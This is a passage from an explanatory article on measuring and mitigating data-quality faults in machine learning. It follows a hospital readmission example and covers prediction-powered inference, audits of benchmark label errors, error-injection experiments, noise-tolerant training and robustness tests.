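On the phoned patients, the cheap labels make the model look four points too good. The estimate is therefore 92% − 4%, or 88%. The 95% interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of (cheap − trusted) / n + variance of cheap / N)

If the language model was wrong about 28 of the 400, the margin of error is about ±2.6 points, compared with ±3.2 from the phone calls alone. Without the language model, the hospital would have needed about 600 calls to get the same margin.

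The readmission model made the same mistake as the language model in 22 of those 28 cases, perhaps because neither had any information from the hospital across the river. The correction for random errors would have raised the 92% to almost 99%. Prediction-powered inference adjusts the figure in the right direction because it uses the phone calls to measure the effect of the errors, rather than assuming how the errors are distributed.

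If the cheap labels are bad enough, the basic method gives a wider interval than the phone calls alone. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by adding a weight, λ, for how much the cheap labels count. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) uses the same idea to reduce the human labelling needed in evaluations, and writes it as

estimate = λ × (average cheap score over N cases) + (average of trusted score minus λ × cheap score over n cases)

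Setting λ to 0 ignores the untrusted labels, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and if λ is chosen well, the interval is no wider than with the trusted labels alone. For the hospital, the best value is about 0.73, which narrows the interval slightly, to ±2.5 points.

By the rule of thumb in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the trusted sample can shrink by a fraction of roughly R², the squared correlation between untrusted and trusted scores. R² is 0.41 in this example, so about 240 calls would give the precision that 400 give on their own. With a correlation of 0.3, the sample could shrink by only 9%.

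Angelopoulos and colleagues make no assumption about how accurate the program's labels are, but in the basic version both samples must come from the same population and the program must not have trained on either. The trusted labels must also be true. If the sickest patients don't answer the phone, the 400 are no longer a random sample, and the estimate is biased even though its narrow confidence interval makes it look reliable.

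### What audits of well-known test sets found

Northcutt and colleagues checked ten widely used public test sets, or benchmarks, of pictures, text and sound, and found that on average at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. AI researchers depend on such benchmarks and for years mostly took the labels for granted. The team used confident learning to flag suspicious labels, then showed each flagged example to five online workers. For the two largest sets, they showed the workers only a sample of the flagged examples. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it. On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags. Error rates ranged from 0.15% for the handwritten digits in MNIST to about 10% for the sketches in QuickDraw.

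The true average error rate is probably higher, because this procedure misses any errors the software doesn't flag. When experts checked 1,000 unflagged ImageNet pictures, they found problems with the labels of 16%, which would raise the estimated error rate for the whole set from 6% to nearly 20%. More than half of those pictures fit both the given label and another one, so calling all of these labels wrong slightly overstates the problem.

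Correcting the errors hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models, but it drastically changed their ranking on the mislabelled pictures alone. On those pictures, NASNet, a large model, fell from first place to 29th, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Some reversal was to be expected, because a model that had matched a wrong label is marked wrong once the label is corrected. But the larger models also matched the wrong labels more often, possibly because they had learned the labellers' habits. (The researchers had used ResNet-50 to flag the suspicious pictures, which may have favoured similar models.) The researchers calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 on the whole test if the share of mislabelled pictures rose from about 3% to 9%, which is close to the hospital's 8%.

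Recent audits have found much higher error rates in harder tests. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems built by the research organisation Epoch AI. OpenAI funded the work and received exclusive access to part of the set. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) cites an estimate from the benchmark's release that 7% of the problems were faulty. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, and Epoch AI planned a thorough human review before publishing new scores, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch AI then corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original set, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026).

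Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that every model scored higher on the corrected version and that rankings stayed similar. One would expect this if the mistakes in the answer key were unrelated to the models' own. The answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions, so a model will almost never match a wrong one by accident, and a correct solution to a faulty problem scores zero.

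The faulty problems also made it harder to tell what the models could not do. In October 2025, Epoch AI pooled all its runs and found that the models had never solved 125 of the 290 problems in the three easier tiers. It allowed for errors in 10% of the problems and judged another 20% to be likely out of reach. The later audit corrected or removed 128 problems in those tiers. These may not be the same problems the models failed to solve, but the failures were weaker evidence of a limit than they had seemed.

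Programming benchmarks use software tests instead of labels. The model writes code to fix a problem and passes if the code passes the tests. SWE-bench Verified has 500 such tasks, which OpenAI chose in 2024 after three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidates. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4% of 138 tasks that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each of these tasks, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. In one task, the tests require a function with a particular name that the task description never mentions, so many correct solutions fail.

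That 59.4% does not apply to all 500 tasks, because OpenAI picked tasks that a model kept failing. If the other 362 were all sound, the overall rate would be 16%. Picking failed tasks is a good way to find tests that reject correct code, but it works poorly for finding those that accept incorrect code.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors thought almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning included a parameter from the project's release notes. The tests required this parameter, but the task description didn't mention it. A model that has the original fix in its training data can pass a test that rejects every other correct fix. Faulty tests therefore give higher scores to models that have memorised the answers, much as the hospital's faulty labels give a higher score to a model that has learned the archive's errors.

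OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, then audited that benchmark too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for 731 public tasks and flagged 286. AI agents that could run the code investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision on each, finding 200 broken. A separate review by five engineers per task found 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of tasks were broken overall and withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong forum post, reports a lower range of 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable, based on an audit of the whole set.

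This time the reviewers also looked for tests that were too weak. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. Frontier models' pass rate on the 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model at 80.3% passes 587 tasks, so even if it solved every sound one, it must also have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the agents' count, or 105 by the engineers'. Weak tests could explain some of those passes. In others, the model may have guessed or memorized what an unfair test required.

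## Measuring how training errors change the model

Once the hospital has a test set with reference labels, it can measure how much the faults in its archive affect the model. Even if it knows that 8% of the training labels are wrong, it can't tell from that figure how much better the model would be with correct ones. It could find out by correcting all 10,000 records and retraining, but that would cost too much. Researchers usually do the reverse, deliberately damaging nearly clean data and measuring how the model changes.

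### Injecting errors

The experiment runs as follows.

1. Take the cleanest data available and set aside a test set that nobody will alter.
2. Choose one kind of error, such as a flipped label, and inject it into a fixed share of the training records.
3. Train the model on the damaged records and score it on the test set.
4. Repeat at higher error rates, with the same model settings.
5. Repeat the whole series with several random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices, such as which records it damages.

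The seeds matter because a model's score varies from run to run even on clean data. If F1 has a standard deviation of 0.02 between runs, and the hospital averages five runs at each error rate, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.013, so a fall of 0.01 could easily be chance. With 30 runs at each rate, the standard error is about 0.005.

The test set stays clean so that any change in the score comes from the training data. Adding errors only to the inputs of a trained model is a separate experiment, which tests how well the model performs on bad data in use.

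The hospital has no clean archive to start from. If it flips 20% of labels in an archive where 8% are already wrong, some flips will correct wrong labels, and the true error rate will be 0.08 × 0.8 + 0.92 × 0.2, or about 25%. The resulting curve starts at 8%, so it doesn't show how much the existing errors harm the model, which is what the hospital most wants to know. A few thousand records that the hospital has matched against insurance claims would make a better starting point, even though they would give the model less training data.

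Injected errors are also often more random than real ones. Suppose the hospital takes those matched records, in which 12% of patients were readmitted, and flips 8% of the labels at random. The share labelled "readmitted" rises to about 18%. In the real archive, which has the same 8% error rate, that share is only 10%, because most of the errors hide readmissions. The experiment would therefore push the model towards overestimating risk, when the real errors push it towards underestimating it. When staff rechecked 400 records, they found wrong labels for 42% of the patients who had really been readmitted and 3.4% of the others. The hospital should inject errors at those rates instead.

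The evaluation should also score groups separately. Suppose the test set contains 100 readmissions, ten of them among patients from across the river. If training errors cause the model to find only two of those ten instead of six, overall recall falls only from 60% to 56%, but recall for patients from across the river falls from 60% to 20%.

### The Error Sensitivity Profile

A series of experiments like this produces a curve for every combination of model, feature and kind of error. Maurino (2026), in *Measuring the Sensitivity of Classification Models with the Error Sensitivity Profile*, proposed summarising each curve in three parts. Suppose the hospital's model gets these scores:

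| Share of values damaged | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 on the clean test set | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

**Error Performance Correlation** is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the error rate and the score, with its sign reversed. It is positive if more errors go with worse scores, and 1 if the points lie exactly on a falling straight line. Here it is 0.90. It does not measure how far the score falls. A model whose F1 fell steadily from 0.800 to 0.796 as errors increased would get a 1, even though the loss is too small to matter.

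**Area under the Error-Performance Curve** measures the size of the change. It is the average difference from the clean score across the range of error rates, divided by the clean score. The differences here are 0, −0.01, −0.04, −0.12 and −0.30. Joining the points with straight lines gives an average of −0.08. Dividing that by the clean score of 0.80 gives −10%, so the model lost a tenth of its clean score on average.

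**The piecewise slopes** describe the curve's shape. The method splits the curve wherever it changes direction and fits a straight line to each piece. The hospital's curve falls all the way, so it gets one slope, a loss of about 0.07 for every 20 points of error. This single slope hides how the losses grow. The four steps down are 0.01, 0.03, 0.08 and 0.18, so 60% of the fall comes in the last step. The hospital should look at these steps as well as the profile. If only a few per cent of its values are wrong, and the errors resemble the injected ones, correcting them would barely improve the model.

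Maurino tried the method on records of 12,330 visits to an online shop, where the task is to predict whether the visitor buys something. The experiment covered 728 scenarios, each a combination of one of 14 models, a kind of error, and the feature or features it affected. Maurino ran each scenario with 30 seeds and error rates up to 80%. To pass, a scenario's scores at the 80% error rate had to differ significantly from its clean scores, after a correction for multiple tests, and the average change had to exceed 5% of the baseline. Without the correction, 728 tests at the usual 5% level would produce about 36 false alarms. Of the 728 scenarios, 44 (6%) met both criteria. When the threshold for the average change was lowered to 3%, 115 scenarios passed, and when it was raised to 10%, 36 did.

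This suggests that most models can tolerate a great deal of damage to a single feature, presumably because the other features carry much of the same information. More surprisingly, the errors raised F1 in 40 of the 44 cases. A classifier trained by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the model's internal numbers after each small batch of records, accounted for 34 of the 44. With extreme values injected into one minor feature, the classifier's F1 improved by 87% on average over the range, but it collapsed when the error rate exceeded 60%.

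Maurino suspects that the extreme values happened to make the rarer class, buyers, easier to separate. Alternatively, the model may have been badly set up, since Maurino left every model at its default settings. F1 cannot exceed 1, so an average improvement of 87% means that the model scored below 0.54 on clean data in at least some runs. Results were similar on a second data set, of 1,000 German loans, where 77 of 980 scenarios passed and the same classifier accounted for 47 of them.

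The experiments also included wrong labels, but Maurino reports that all the significant effects came from damaged features. This is hard to believe for a task with two classes, because flipping 80% of the labels should teach a model the reversed answers. Before relying on the accompanying software, Dirtify, a hospital should check what the software does to labels.

### Which faults matter for which task

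Budach and colleagues injected faults along six dimensions of data quality, in steps of ten percentage points for most dimensions, and averaged five runs at each step. Their 2022 preprint covers 15 algorithms and nine data sets. The journal version covers 19 algorithms, according to the Hasso Plattner Institute's *Article published in the journal Information Systems* (2025).

The preprint compares classification, which picks a label, with regression, which predicts a number, such as the price of a house. These were the effects of damaging only the training data:

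| Fault in the training data | Classification | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Surprisingly small loss, with one exception | Heavy loss |
| Wrong feature values | Often little loss at first, then a steep one | Clear loss |
| Wrong labels | At most 10% of F1 for most algorithms with up to 20% of labels wrong | Strong loss on most data sets, with large differences between algorithms |
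| Inconsistent names | Little loss | Moderate loss, but severe for plain linear regression |
| Duplicates | Almost none, except on the smallest data set | Almost none |
| Class imbalance | Gradual loss once one class becomes scarce | Little loss until the imbalance is high |

The exception for missing values was a support vector machine, a model that separates two classes with a boundary. Its performance on telephone customers' records held up until about half the values were missing, then fell sharply. The researchers removed values completely at random, so these results don't apply to a hospital where doctors skip the kidney test for patients who look well.

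Duplicates did the most harm in a set of 1,000 loan records, where a decision tree and a neural network both got worse. The network's performance dropped with only 5% duplication. In such a small data set, a repeated record gives one customer too much weight. The effect of imbalance was one-sided. Training data that were more balanced than real life did little harm, so a hospital where one patient in ten returns could train on equal numbers of both outcomes. (It would then have to adjust the predicted risks, which would be too high.)

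The effect of wrong labels depended heavily on the regression algorithm. Random errors added to used-car prices made tree-based models much worse but hardly changed linear regression. The errors averaged out to zero, so they scattered the points around the fitted line without moving it. Errors in one direction, such as recording every price 10% too low, would have moved the line.

The study also covered clustering, which sorts records into groups without training labels. Inconsistent names had no effect on two clustering methods, but even a low rate of them badly disrupted a third, which merges similar records step by step. A hospital therefore can't rely on a general ranking of faults and has to test the model it means to use.

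Budach and colleagues also measured what happens when the training labels are right and the test labels are wrong. Each additional 20% of wrong test labels lowered the model's score by up to about 10%. This roughly fits the formula for random label errors in the previous section, which implies a drop of h(2a − 1), where h is the share of wrong labels and a is the model's true accuracy. Under this formula, the drop is larger for more accurate models. When 20% of the test labels are wrong, a model that is right 75% of the time scores 10 points too low, and one that is right 95% of the time scores 18 points too low.

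### When all the models fail together

Karr and Ruane (2026), in *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance*, damaged the training data much more heavily. Their classifiers had to decide whether a short piece of DNA came from an adenovirus, the SARS virus or the virus that causes COVID-19. They used 5,869 pieces to train four kinds of classifier, including a neural network and a random forest (which combines the votes of many decision trees), and 6,000 pieces to test them, 2,000 from each virus. With clean training data, the classifiers were right about 74% to 86% of the time.

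DNA is a string of four letters, called bases. The researchers changed each base in the training data to another with a given probability, retrained the classifiers and tested them on the unaltered test pieces. Accuracy fell steadily, at nearly the same rate for all four classifiers, until the probability reached about 0.75. It then dropped abruptly and never recovered, because every classifier labelled almost every piece "adenovirus". About a third of these predictions were correct, but only because a third of the test pieces came from the adenovirus.

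Agreement between the classifiers, by contrast, was high while the data were good, because the classifiers were mostly right. It fell sharply around 0.75, then rose again because they were all wrong in the same way. Teams sometimes take agreement between models as a sign that an answer is correct, or let the models vote. Neither method works if all the models have learned the same errors from one bad data set. For example, four models trained on the hospital's archive could all wrongly predict that a patient across the river will stay home.

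Karr and Ruane leave open why the collapse came at 0.75, and suggest that the number depends on the setting. The likely reason is that at a mutation probability of 0.75, the training data contain no information about the viruses. If a changed base is equally likely to become any of the other three, then at a mutation probability of m, the original base survives with probability 1 − m and each alternative appears with probability m/3. These are equal when m is 0.75, so all four letters are equally likely whatever the original was. By the same reasoning, the limit for random label errors is 50% with two classes and 67% with three. Budach and colleagues found that once errors reached this limit, where the share of correct training labels is one divided by the number of classes, every algorithm did worse than guessing labels in their usual proportions.

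A variant of the experiment is closer to the hospital's situation because the damage followed a pattern. When the researchers damaged the data for two viruses and left the third alone, predictions shifted towards the undamaged virus, until the classifiers assigned nearly every test piece to it. This happened with all three classifiers, whichever virus was spared, because clean test data look more like clean training data than like noise. If the hospital's staff enter details hurriedly for the very sick patients who later return, and carefully for everyone else, a model trained on those records would tend to predict "not readmitted" for new patients whose records are in good order, even if the training labels were perfect.

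Karr and Ruane repeated only their main experiment, and only once, so some of the odder results may be due to chance. Their neural network was also very small, and its answers varied widely when they changed labels instead of bases. They do not claim that other tasks would show the same collapse.

### How models memorise wrong labels

In Budach and colleagues' tests on telephone customer data, linear models performed well until about half the training labels were wrong and then declined steeply, while the other models declined more steadily. The difference probably arises because some models can memorise individual records.

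A linear model of the hospital's 20 features has only 21 adjustable numbers, far too few to fit 10,000 patients one by one, so its fit is a compromise in which scattered errors largely cancel out. A decision tree can keep splitting the archive until almost every patient has a separate branch, and so reproduce every label, right or wrong. A new patient then gets the label of whichever old patient lands on the same branch. If such a tree would be right 90% of the time with correct labels, then with 20% of them flipped at random it will be right 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%, of the time.

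Large neural networks can memorise too, but they usually learn broad patterns first, because the adjustments that reduce the total error fastest early in training are the ones that suit many records at once. An isolated wrong label contradicts similar records, so the network fits it badly at this stage. Once the network fits most records well, the remaining error comes mainly from the exceptions, and further training fits those one at a time. This explains why Li, Fan and colleagues could easily pick out mislabelled pictures early in training but hardly at all later.

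An injection experiment can directly measure how many wrong labels a model has learned, because the researchers know which labels they changed. After each pass through the training data, they can count how many of the changed labels the model reproduces on its training records, and score the model on clean data. Typically, as that count climbs, the clean score rises, levels off and then declines. A high score on the training records is not good evidence that the model is accurate, since part of it may come from reproducing errors.

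Patterned errors behave differently. The sixty false labels across the river form a broad pattern, so the network can learn them early, and they cause harm even if it memorises no individual records. Even the linear model will learn them if it has the patient's address.

### Models that arrive already trained

Some newer models make predictions from a table of data without the usual training on it. The best known, TabPFN, was trained in advance on a huge collection of artificial tables. A user gives it labelled records along with new cases, and it predicts the missing labels in one pass, without adjusting its parameters. This means it can't memorise wrong labels over many passes, though they can still mislead it.

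*Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (Hu and Ghelichi, 2026) tested TabPFN on artificial tables of 6,000 records with 16 features, only two of which were related to the label. It found no decline in performance when up to 35% of the labels were flipped at random. That looks much better than the results for ordinary classifiers, but the paper tested no other model on the same tables, so a simple one might have done just as well. The comparison is also limited because the tables were artificial, like those TabPFN had trained on, and the errors had no pattern.

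The measure they used, ROC-AUC, was also forgiving. It is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. It depends only on the order of the predictions, which random flips tend to preserve, as with the careless clerks' errors. The predicted risks can still be badly wrong. If a model learns perfectly from records with 35% of the labels flipped, it will predict a 35% risk for a patient with no risk. A hospital that sends a nurse to everyone with a predicted risk above 30% would then have to send one to every patient.

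Hu and Ghelichi also tracked which features the model weighted most, and it continued to favour the two useful ones. They think its pretraining taught it to look for relationships that hold across a whole table, but say this remains a hypothesis.

### Training that tolerates errors

If the hospital can't correct its labels, it can change how the model learns from them. The simplest method is to stop training early, when the model scores highest on a small set of trusted labels. The model then memorises fewer of the scattered errors, but it still learns the pattern of errors involving the river, because it picks that up before training stops.

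Another method changes the loss, the formula that measures how badly the model fits each record. The standard loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the record's label. Under this loss, each record pulls on the model's raw score with a force of 1 − p, so a mislabelled record with p at 0.05 pulls with a force of 0.95, 19 times the force of a record that fits well, with p at 0.95. If the loss is 1 − p instead, the force becomes p(1 − p), and both records pull equally at 0.0475. This reduces the influence of mislabelled records, but also that of correctly labelled exceptions. The fit young man who came back after a fall had p at 0.10, so his pull drops from 0.90 to 0.09, and the model will learn less from patients like him.

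A third method uses what the hospital knows about its errors. In the sample of 400, 42% of the patients who had really been readmitted had the wrong label, as did 3.4% of the others. For a patient whose true risk is r, the chance of a "readmitted" label is therefore

0.58r + 0.034(1 − r)

The model predicts r, the software converts it with this formula, and training compares the result with the label. A patient with a true risk of 30% should have a "readmitted" label about 20% of the time, so fitting the archive no longer pushes the model's estimate down. The sample had only 48 readmitted patients, so the 42% could be anywhere from about 28% to 56%.

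This correction can handle patterned errors if the hospital knows the pattern. Among patients across the river, 60% of those who relapsed have a false label, so the chance of a "readmitted" label is only 0.4r, where r is the true rate. A separate formula for that group converts a recorded rate of 4% to the true 10%. But the hospital has to get the 0.4 from phone calls or the other hospital's records, because it can't be worked out from the archive.

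Faulty features need a different approach. Sabella, Archetti and colleagues (2026), in *QuAIL*, describe a way to tell a neural network which columns to distrust. The method multiplies each feature by an adjustable number, called a gate, before it enters the network. Each feature also has a quality score q between 0 and 1, and training adds a penalty whenever a gate moves away from a reference value:

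penalty = average over features of w × (gate − reference value)²

In the simplest version, the weight w is 1 − q, where q is the quality score. If the hospital gives age a quality score of 0.95 and the kidney test 0.50, their weights are 0.05 and 0.50, so the method penalizes changes to the kidney test's gate ten times as strongly as changes to age's gate. Every few passes, the method resets the reference values to the current gates, so even the gates of features with low quality scores can change slowly.

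The researchers tested the method on 50 public data sets after damaging about 10% of the feature values in the training data. The damage was either random or patterned. Patterned damage depended on the values themselves, so extreme numbers were more likely to go missing and one category was regularly mistaken for another. Compared with an ordinary neural network, the method improved F1 by an average of 1.0% with random damage and 1.9% with patterned damage. On regression tasks, it improved R², the share of the variation in the outcome that the model explains, by 3.0% and 1.3%. Small data sets benefited most.

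These gains are modest, and some of them may come from extra tuning, since Sabella and colleagues started from their eight best ordinary networks and then searched for good settings for the new method. They had also injected the faults themselves, so they could readily tell which features were bad. The hospital would have to work out its quality scores from the checks on its archive. The researchers kept every label correct, so their results don't show how the method would work for patients whose readmissions the archive missed.

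## Testing the model on faulty, missing and unfamiliar inputs

The experiments so far changed the training records and then retrained the model. Once the hospital has chosen a model, it also needs to test that model on changed inputs without retraining it, because the night shift will leave fields blank, a laboratory will change its units, and a rural clinic will send patients unlike any in the archive.

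The hospital can copy the records of the 400 patients whose outcomes staff checked by phone, damage the copy in one specific way, run the model on both versions, and compare the scores. The labels stay the same, because a typing error in a patient's age doesn't change whether he came back. Since both scores come from the same patients, the difference is fairly precise. If 12 predictions go from right to wrong and four go from wrong to right, accuracy falls by 2 points, give or take 2. With two separate samples of 400, the margin of error would be more than 4 points.

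### Choosing the faults

The tests should use faults that the hospital's own systems and staff produce. Nurses, clerks and the people who maintain the software will know most of them.

| Fault | How to imitate it | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory changes the units of the kidney test | Multiply the result by 88.4 | Share of patients affected |
| The night shift leaves fields blank | Delete values | Number of blank fields per patient |
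| A bedside monitor drops out | Delete the last readings | Hours lost |
| A clerk types 17 for 71 | Swap the digits of the age | Share of patients affected |
| The hospital adopts new diagnosis codes | Replace the old codes | Share of codes changed |
| A scanned referral letter is blurred | Blur the image before software reads it | Strength of the blur |

*JENGA* (Schelter, Rukat and Biessmann, 2021) describes a free program that runs such tests on tables. It can delete values, swap two columns, multiply values by 10, 100 or 1,000, add random noise and garble letters. It can also concentrate the damage in certain kinds of record, which matters if, for example, the night shift leaves the most blanks for emergency patients.

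The program's developers had seen such faults in real systems. In one case, an engineer's code replaced missing ages with zero, so the model treated those people as toddlers.

The next step is to plot performance against severity. If severity means the share of patients affected, and the fault occurs at random, the accuracy plot is a straight line, so two measurements are enough. For example, a model that is right for 90% of sound records and 70% of faulty ones will be right for 85% when a quarter are faulty. If severity means how badly each record is damaged, the shape of the curve is informative, because a model may tolerate three blank fields and fail at six.

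The hospital should plot precision as well as recall. If the model links high kidney results with readmission, the change of units could make it flag nearly every patient. Recall would rise to almost 100%, which looks like an improvement, while precision would fall towards 12%, the share of patients who are readmitted.

Schelter and colleagues tried their program on a model that uses census data to predict whether a person has a high income. They deleted 1%, 10%, 50% or 99% of the values in one column at a time, repeating each test ten times. Deleting values for type of employer had almost no effect, while deleting values for marital status did the most harm. They also compared three ways to fill the gaps, and none was always best.

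The program can also check whether validation rules would have caught each harmful fault. The hospital should worry most about faults that lower the score but pass every rule.

### What fills the gap

The software that prepares the inputs can matter as much as the model. *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* (2026) reports tests of models that interpret sensor readings from plasma experiments. When half the readings were replaced by zero, error rose by 145% for XGBoost, a model built from decision trees, and by 57% for an LSTM, a neural network that reads sequences. When the software repeated the last good reading instead, the LSTM's error barely rose. A hospital that tests its model without the software that prepares its inputs could therefore get misleading results.

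Training can also help models cope with broken sensors. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026) tested models when software detected a broken sensor and replaced its readings with that sensor's average. Most models got worse, but one trained with inputs randomly switched off was, on average, nearly unaffected. This result depends on the software detecting the broken sensor.

False values can do more harm than missing ones. *Are Tabular Foundation Models Robust to Realistic Query Distribution Shifts* (2026) corrupted the test inputs of models that predict disease from gut bacteria, but left the values for the most informative bacteria unchanged. Every kind of corruption lowered performance, and falsely recording small amounts of absent bacteria lowered it the most.

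### Measuring the loss

The simplest measure is the accuracy drop, which is the score on clean inputs minus the score on damaged ones. *FlagGAM* (2026) calculates the drop in ROC-AUC instead, with 25% and 50% of values damaged, and tests every model on the same damaged records so that none gets an easier test. It cautions that the model with the smallest drop may not have the highest score on damaged data. For example, a model that falls from 90% to 76% is still slightly better on damaged inputs than one that falls from 80% to 75%. If the hospital knows how often the fault occurs, it can weight the clean and damaged scores by that frequency and choose the model with the higher total.

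Drops from different faults are hard to combine, because heavy fog hides more of a picture than a small change in brightness. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, dealt with this by comparing every model with a fixed older one. Their test set, ImageNet-C, applies 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur, snow and heavy file compression, to ImageNet pictures at five severities. For each kind of damage,

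corruption error = (sum of the model's error rates at the five severities) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates at the same severities)

AlexNet is an image classifier from 2012. The average over the 15 kinds is the mean corruption error, and lower is better. Suppose a newer classifier and AlexNet make these errors in fog:

| Error rate | Clean | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer classifier | 24% | 40% | 47% | 55% | 62% | 71% |
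| AlexNet | 44% | 60% | 68% | 76% | 83% | 88% |

Over the five severities, the newer classifier's error rates sum to 275 and AlexNet's to 375, so the corruption error is 73%. But the newer classifier was already better on clean pictures. The relative version of the measure first subtracts each model's clean error at every severity, which leaves 155 for both (275 − 120 and 375 − 220). The relative corruption error is therefore 100%, meaning that fog raises both models' error rates by the same amount overall.

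Hendrycks and Dietterich tested how well image classifiers handle corrupted images. ResNet-50 had a mean corruption error of 76.7%, on a scale where AlexNet scores 100%, but they found that hardly any of this improvement came from better resistance to corruption.

An average over severities also doesn't show whether models rank differently at different severities. *CNS-Bench* (2025) found that they can, both on its own gradual changes and on ImageNet-C's contrast test. A hospital that mostly sees mild faults should compare models on mild faults.

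### Accuracy for the worst group

Suppose the hospital tests 1,000 patients. The model is right for 95% of the 900 who live nearby and 60% of the 100 who live across the river:

(900 × 0.95 + 100 × 0.60) / 1,000 = (855 + 60) / 1,000 = 91.5%

The overall figure does not show that the model is wrong for two in five patients across the river. Its worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any group, is 60%. Another model that is right for 93% of the first group and 80% of the second would have almost the same overall accuracy, 91.7%, but its worst-group accuracy would be 20 points higher.

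Gaps this large occur in practice. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested a model that detects toxic online comments. It was right 92.2% of the time on average but only 56.0% of the time for the worst demographic group. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) reports that TabPFN, the pretrained model for tables, had an average score of 79.6 and a worst-group score of 66.8 across three US states. One version of the paper's method raised the worst-group score by 4.3 points on average but lowered it by 6.1 points in Massachusetts.

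The hospital needs enough patients in each group. With 100 patients, the 60% score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. When the hospital tests many groups, the lowest score is partly bad luck. If the model were 90% accurate in each of 20 groups of 100 patients, the lowest score would typically be about 84%. The hospital should choose the groups before testing and retest the model on new patients from the lowest-scoring group.

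The test also needs reference labels for each group, because the readmissions missing from the archive would make the model look better than it is for patients across the river.

### Tests that need no labels

The hospital can find some errors without knowing the right answers. One test is to change a detail in a patient's record that should not affect the prediction, such as replacing "HF" with "heart failure" or changing the ward from 7B to an identical one upstairs. If the prediction changes, at least one of the two answers must be wrong, since the patient is the same. The hospital can run this test on all 8,400 recent discharges without phoning any patients. If changing the ward code alters 420 predictions, the model has made at least 420 errors across the two runs.

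Hendrycks and Dietterich built a test of this kind from short sequences in which an image slowly tilts, slides or brightens. They measured the flip probability, the chance that a classifier's answer changes from one frame to the next, and found that classifiers of the time were surprisingly unstable.

The other kind of test makes a change that should move the prediction in a known direction. For example, adding two emergency admissions in the past month to a patient's record should not lower the predicted risk. A model that predicts "not readmitted" for everyone passes every test of the first kind, but it fails these tests if they require the predicted risk to rise.

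Testers still have to know how the prediction should change, and the obvious expectation can be wrong. A more serious diagnosis might correctly lower the predicted risk of readmission if many patients with that diagnosis die at home. But when the expectation is right, the tests can expose errors that don't show up when predictions are checked against the archive's labels. If hospital staff change patients' recorded addresses to the other side of the river and the predicted risk falls, they should ask why, because living farther from the hospital doesn't make patients healthier. The test would miss the problem if the model had inferred the address from another column, such as the family doctor's name.

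### When the cleaning changes after training

Hospitals often change the software that cleans incoming records without retraining the model. Nevin et al. (2025), in *The effects of mismatched train and test data cleaning pipelines*, tested how this affects models that predict numbers. They used two real data sets with naturally occurring faults. The models predicted a person's age in a set of 32,561 census records and the price in a set of 33,145 Airbnb listings.

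The researchers cleaned the census data in three ways and the Airbnb data in 98 ways, combining different treatments of missing values, outliers and duplicates. They trained three kinds of tree-based model on each cleaned version of the training data, then tested every model on every cleaned version of the test data. Repeating this over 20 random splits produced about 6,000 models.

For 93 of the 98 ways of cleaning the Airbnb test data, the random forest scored highest when it was trained on data cleaned a different way. The difference in score between the best cleaning of the training data and the one that matched the test data was statistically significant in 87 of the 98 comparisons. For gradient boosting, another of the models, the differences were not significant.

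The 93 is weaker evidence than it sounds. If all 98 ways of cleaning the training data were equally good, the matching one would come first about once in 98 tries, so its five wins are more than expected by chance. The significance test has a similar weakness, because it compares the matching cleaning with the winner on the same splits used to pick the winner. The study does show that matching doesn't guarantee the best result, but not that a mismatch is generally beneficial.

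How the researchers cleaned the test data often affected the score more than how they cleaned the training data. This may be partly because cleaning made the test easier. Deleting rows with missing values removes some cases, and replacing outlying prices changes the answers the model has to predict. The hospital should therefore use the same patients and reference labels for every cleaning method it compares.

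Mismatches between training and test data can also hurt a model's performance. When the census test data had the word "MISSING" in place of blanks, models trained on data with the same word did much better than models trained without it. Before changing its data-cleaning software, the hospital should run the current model on data cleaned by both the old and new versions.

### Whether artificial damage predicts real change

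Artificial faults are cheap to produce, but a model that withstands them may still fail when the real world changes. The evidence comes mostly from pictures. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, ran 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions, some with artificially altered pictures and others with unaltered pictures from new sources. They asked whether a model did better on the new pictures than its ordinary accuracy would predict:

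effective robustness = accuracy on the new pictures − accuracy expected of a standard model with the same score on the old test

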